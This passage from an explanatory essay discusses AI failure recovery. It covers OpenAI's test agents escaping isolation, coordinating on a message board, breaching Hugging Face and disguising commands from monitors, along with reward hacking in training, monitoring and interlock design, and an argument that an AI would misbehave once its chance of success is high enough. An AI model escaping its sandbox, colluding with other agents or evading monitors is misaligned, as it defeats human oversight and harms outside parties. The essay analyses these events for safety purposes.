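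OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its release process. These tests can catch the same failure if it recurs, even if the explanation for it is wrong, as a list of regressions does for Linux.

### Models that nobody can take back

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer without connecting to the developer. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can take down the file and offer a better one, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have.

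Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model, and 99.9 percent of them delete it when the developer asks. That leaves 100 complete copies, and each owner can make more. Discussing what would have happened if GPT-4o had been an open model, Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute remarked that "you can't roll these things back".

Developers cannot recall published model weights, just as they cannot recall open-source software. But most people who run open-source software want the repairs, whereas someone who uses a model to commit fraud may prefer the faulty version. Publishing weights also helps with repair, because outside researchers can look inside the model for the cause of a fault.

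### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran many copies of them as separate agents and tried to isolate these from one another and from the internet. It also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they were trying to score well on the test.

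OpenAI later brought in two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board and 700 that joined the attack.

The trouble had begun much earlier. Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

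| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' messages, and they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
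| 7 July | Testing resumes after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |

OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents nine days after it happened and 23 days after staff had investigated the June alert. The company's monitoring had produced useful warnings, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how important the message board was. A later alert, on 19 July, prompted the discovery when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems.

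Hugging Face limited the damage sooner. According to Dubach, it responded two days after the agents entered production. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. So its staff could contain the agents without understanding them or even knowing whose they were. But they could not undo all the damage, because the agents had already downloaded private code, and restoring an old version does not reverse that.

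OpenAI could still act, and it stopped the tests. By 23 July its staff reported shutting down everything running the family of research models mainly responsible. On 29 July they found another version still in use. Although OpenAI alone controlled these models and was searching for them urgently, it took more than a week to stop them all.

The repairs in early July are less encouraging. They closed the routes that staff had found, but two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had found another. The maker of the Therac-25 also corrected a real fault and left others. But at OpenAI, the agents were also still inclined to look for ways out.

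Training had strengthened that inclination. OpenAI found that a model had sometimes earned a reward by exploiting weaknesses in its training environment, and such attempts became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The model had also trained during the weeks when the unintended message board and internet access were available. If nobody corrects a failure while a model is still in training, the model may learn to fail in the same way more often, whereas a latent fault in ordinary software stays the same until somebody changes the code.

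### What the investigations could explain

OpenAI offers a fairly detailed explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI had also trained the model to persist, and had trained its models to work together when given a tool for doing so.

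This is good evidence about which agents went astray. It says less about why they went so far, and the two accounts differ on what they wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to disqualify answers that they had obtained in the wrong way. (As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check.)

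Wijk and colleagues could learn this much because the agents wrote out their reasoning. But the team had only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's repairs would work.

They also had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found mistakes in its work and expect that there are more. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out. If a model's faults also affect its reports about those faults, using it to investigate itself risks a common-cause failure.

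A full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One reader of the report's LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes. Aviation's record gives this some support. After Qantas flight 72, for example, Australian investigators traced the dives to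 a pattern of false readings that the designers hadn't foreseen.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

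In September another research model exploited a configuration error and briefly got limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training again and resumed it on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on about 20 September, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which may be a misprint. Frontier models now train without internet access.

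During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown vulnerabilities and reached the internet, though OpenAI says it found no easy route they could use while evading its monitors. METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

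The pauses show that people can still stop. The September escape also seems to have been much shorter than the one in July, so OpenAI had probably become better at noticing and limiting such failures. But it happened only two months later, after much work on containment, so the company hadn't learned to prevent escapes.

Some proposals would require more evidence before training begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and in September 2026 OpenAI called for them before frontier training as well. Requiring one before training would have been relevant to the break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

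A safety case written before training is about a model that doesn't exist yet. Engineers can still test in advance whether any agent could reach the internet, using older models as the attackers. But evidence that the new model won't try has to come from earlier models, which may have behaved differently.

Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This failure was among the easiest to recover from, since no customers depended on the model yet. It also suggests that OpenAI doesn't yet have a dependable way to keep its best models within limits.

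### Only one try

In all of these cases, people remained in charge afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't continue, because at some level of capability an AI that tried to take control from people would succeed and could stop them from taking it back. Engineers can learn from each failure below that level, but after the first serious failure above it, nobody could correct anything. Safeguards would therefore have to work the first time they were really tested.

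The usual reply is that weaker systems will fail first, and people will learn from those failures. The break-in fits this reply. The agents acted long before they could have got away with it for good, and they described their plans in words that investigators could read. OpenAI responded with better isolation, wider monitoring and new rules for stopping a test. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI makes a similar case for limited releases, which let it learn from problems and improve its safeguards before giving more people access.

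But the same post gives a reason for doubt. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment. The newer model often kept trying, and looked for ways around the limits. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier models that agents stop at such limits would have been wrong about the newer one.

Yudkowsky and Soares can also reply that a system's behaviour may change once it could win. Suppose a system has aims that conflict with ours and weighs up its chances. It would gain G by taking control and lose C if it tried and failed. With a chance p of success, it tries only if

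pG > (1 − p)C

Suppose an AI system would gain four times as much from misbehaving successfully as it would lose from a failed attempt. If it weighs the gain and loss by their probabilities, it will misbehave whenever its chance of success is above one in five. It will then behave well in every test that gives it a one in ten chance, however many tests there are, and this perfect record would not show what it would do with a one in three chance.

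The agents in July don't look much like this imaginary system. They took large risks for a better test score, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the other agents. This is some evidence against the idea that today's models wait patiently for a good opportunity. It is weaker evidence about later models, particularly since models can already recognise many tests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

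Much depends on how well corrections carry over to more capable systems. Suppose developers have corrected 20 kinds of failure, and each correction has a 95 percent chance of still working in a system that could prevail over human control. If the corrections fail independently and a single failure is enough for disaster, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If instead the corrections form ten pairs, and disaster requires both corrections in a pair to fail, the chance is only about 2.5 percent.

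That calculation makes the optimists' case look much better, but it assumes that safeguards fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's programs did not. A system clever enough to get around one safeguard may also be clever enough to get around the other. If it searches for a pair of safeguards it can defeat, its chances will be better than the calculation suggests.

### An interlock for AI

An interlock for AI, like the circuits missing from the Therac-25, would have to recognise a dangerous state and stop the system.

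The dangerous state is sometimes easy to define. For example, an agent in a test must not reach computers outside the test. OpenAI's network controls were supposed to prevent this, but they failed because they depended on complicated software that the agents could attack. A computer with no physical connection to other computers would be closer to a real interlock. It would also be less useful, since many tasks need software or information from elsewhere, and most customers want agents that can act in the world.

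Dangerous flattery is much harder to define. A sympathetic reply may help one person and encourage another to do something reckless. No simple circuit can distinguish the two cases, so the safeguard has to be another model or a person, and either may misjudge. A slow attempt to gain influence over people would be harder still, because each step might look like ordinary helpfulness.

OpenAI's new monitoring is partly an attempt to deal with this. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which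 is believable, though OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for.

The agents also attacked the records that such a monitor needs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands, though always on a small scale and in ways that were easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts of this kind it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The investigators' transcripts and the monitors' logs may have been different records. If they weren't, the two statements are hard to reconcile.

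An interlock must also act in time. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. Staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to stop the work if they can't. On 11 July, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and shared them with other agents 26 minutes later. Stopping the work an hour after the agents obtained the credentials would have been too late, but stopping it an hour after they first reached the internet would have been soon enough. OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

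The rule about false alarms may be the most useful change. In June, staff saw the warning and let the test go on, much as the operator at Tyler pressed "P" to proceed. Now they have to stop unless they can explain why the warning is false. This works for a test or a training run because stopping means losing only time and money. If a hospital or an electricity grid comes to depend on an AI system, stopping it could be dangerous too, and staff will have more reason to hope that the alarm is false.

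### Evidence that could change people's minds

People who expect recovery to keep working should worry more if corrected failures keep returning in more capable models, or if outsiders keep finding failures before the developers do, as happened in July. It would be worse to find that a model had behaved well for months and then misbehaved as soon as it gained important access, because that is what the argument about a system weighing its chances predicts. A failure that a developer noticed but couldn't stop would be worse still.

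People who expect only one try should become more hopeful if developers could explain a failure well enough to correctly predict how the next, more capable model would behave. Corrections that kept working over several generations of models would also help, especially if testers could give models what looked like a real chance to escape and confirm that the models didn't suspect a test. Advances in reading models' internal activity would make this evidence much stronger.

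No experiment can completely settle the disagreement, because people can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to take control to see whether it would. A long series of recoveries from smaller failures would still be some evidence, but its strength depends on how similar the systems that failed were to the first one that could succeed in taking control.
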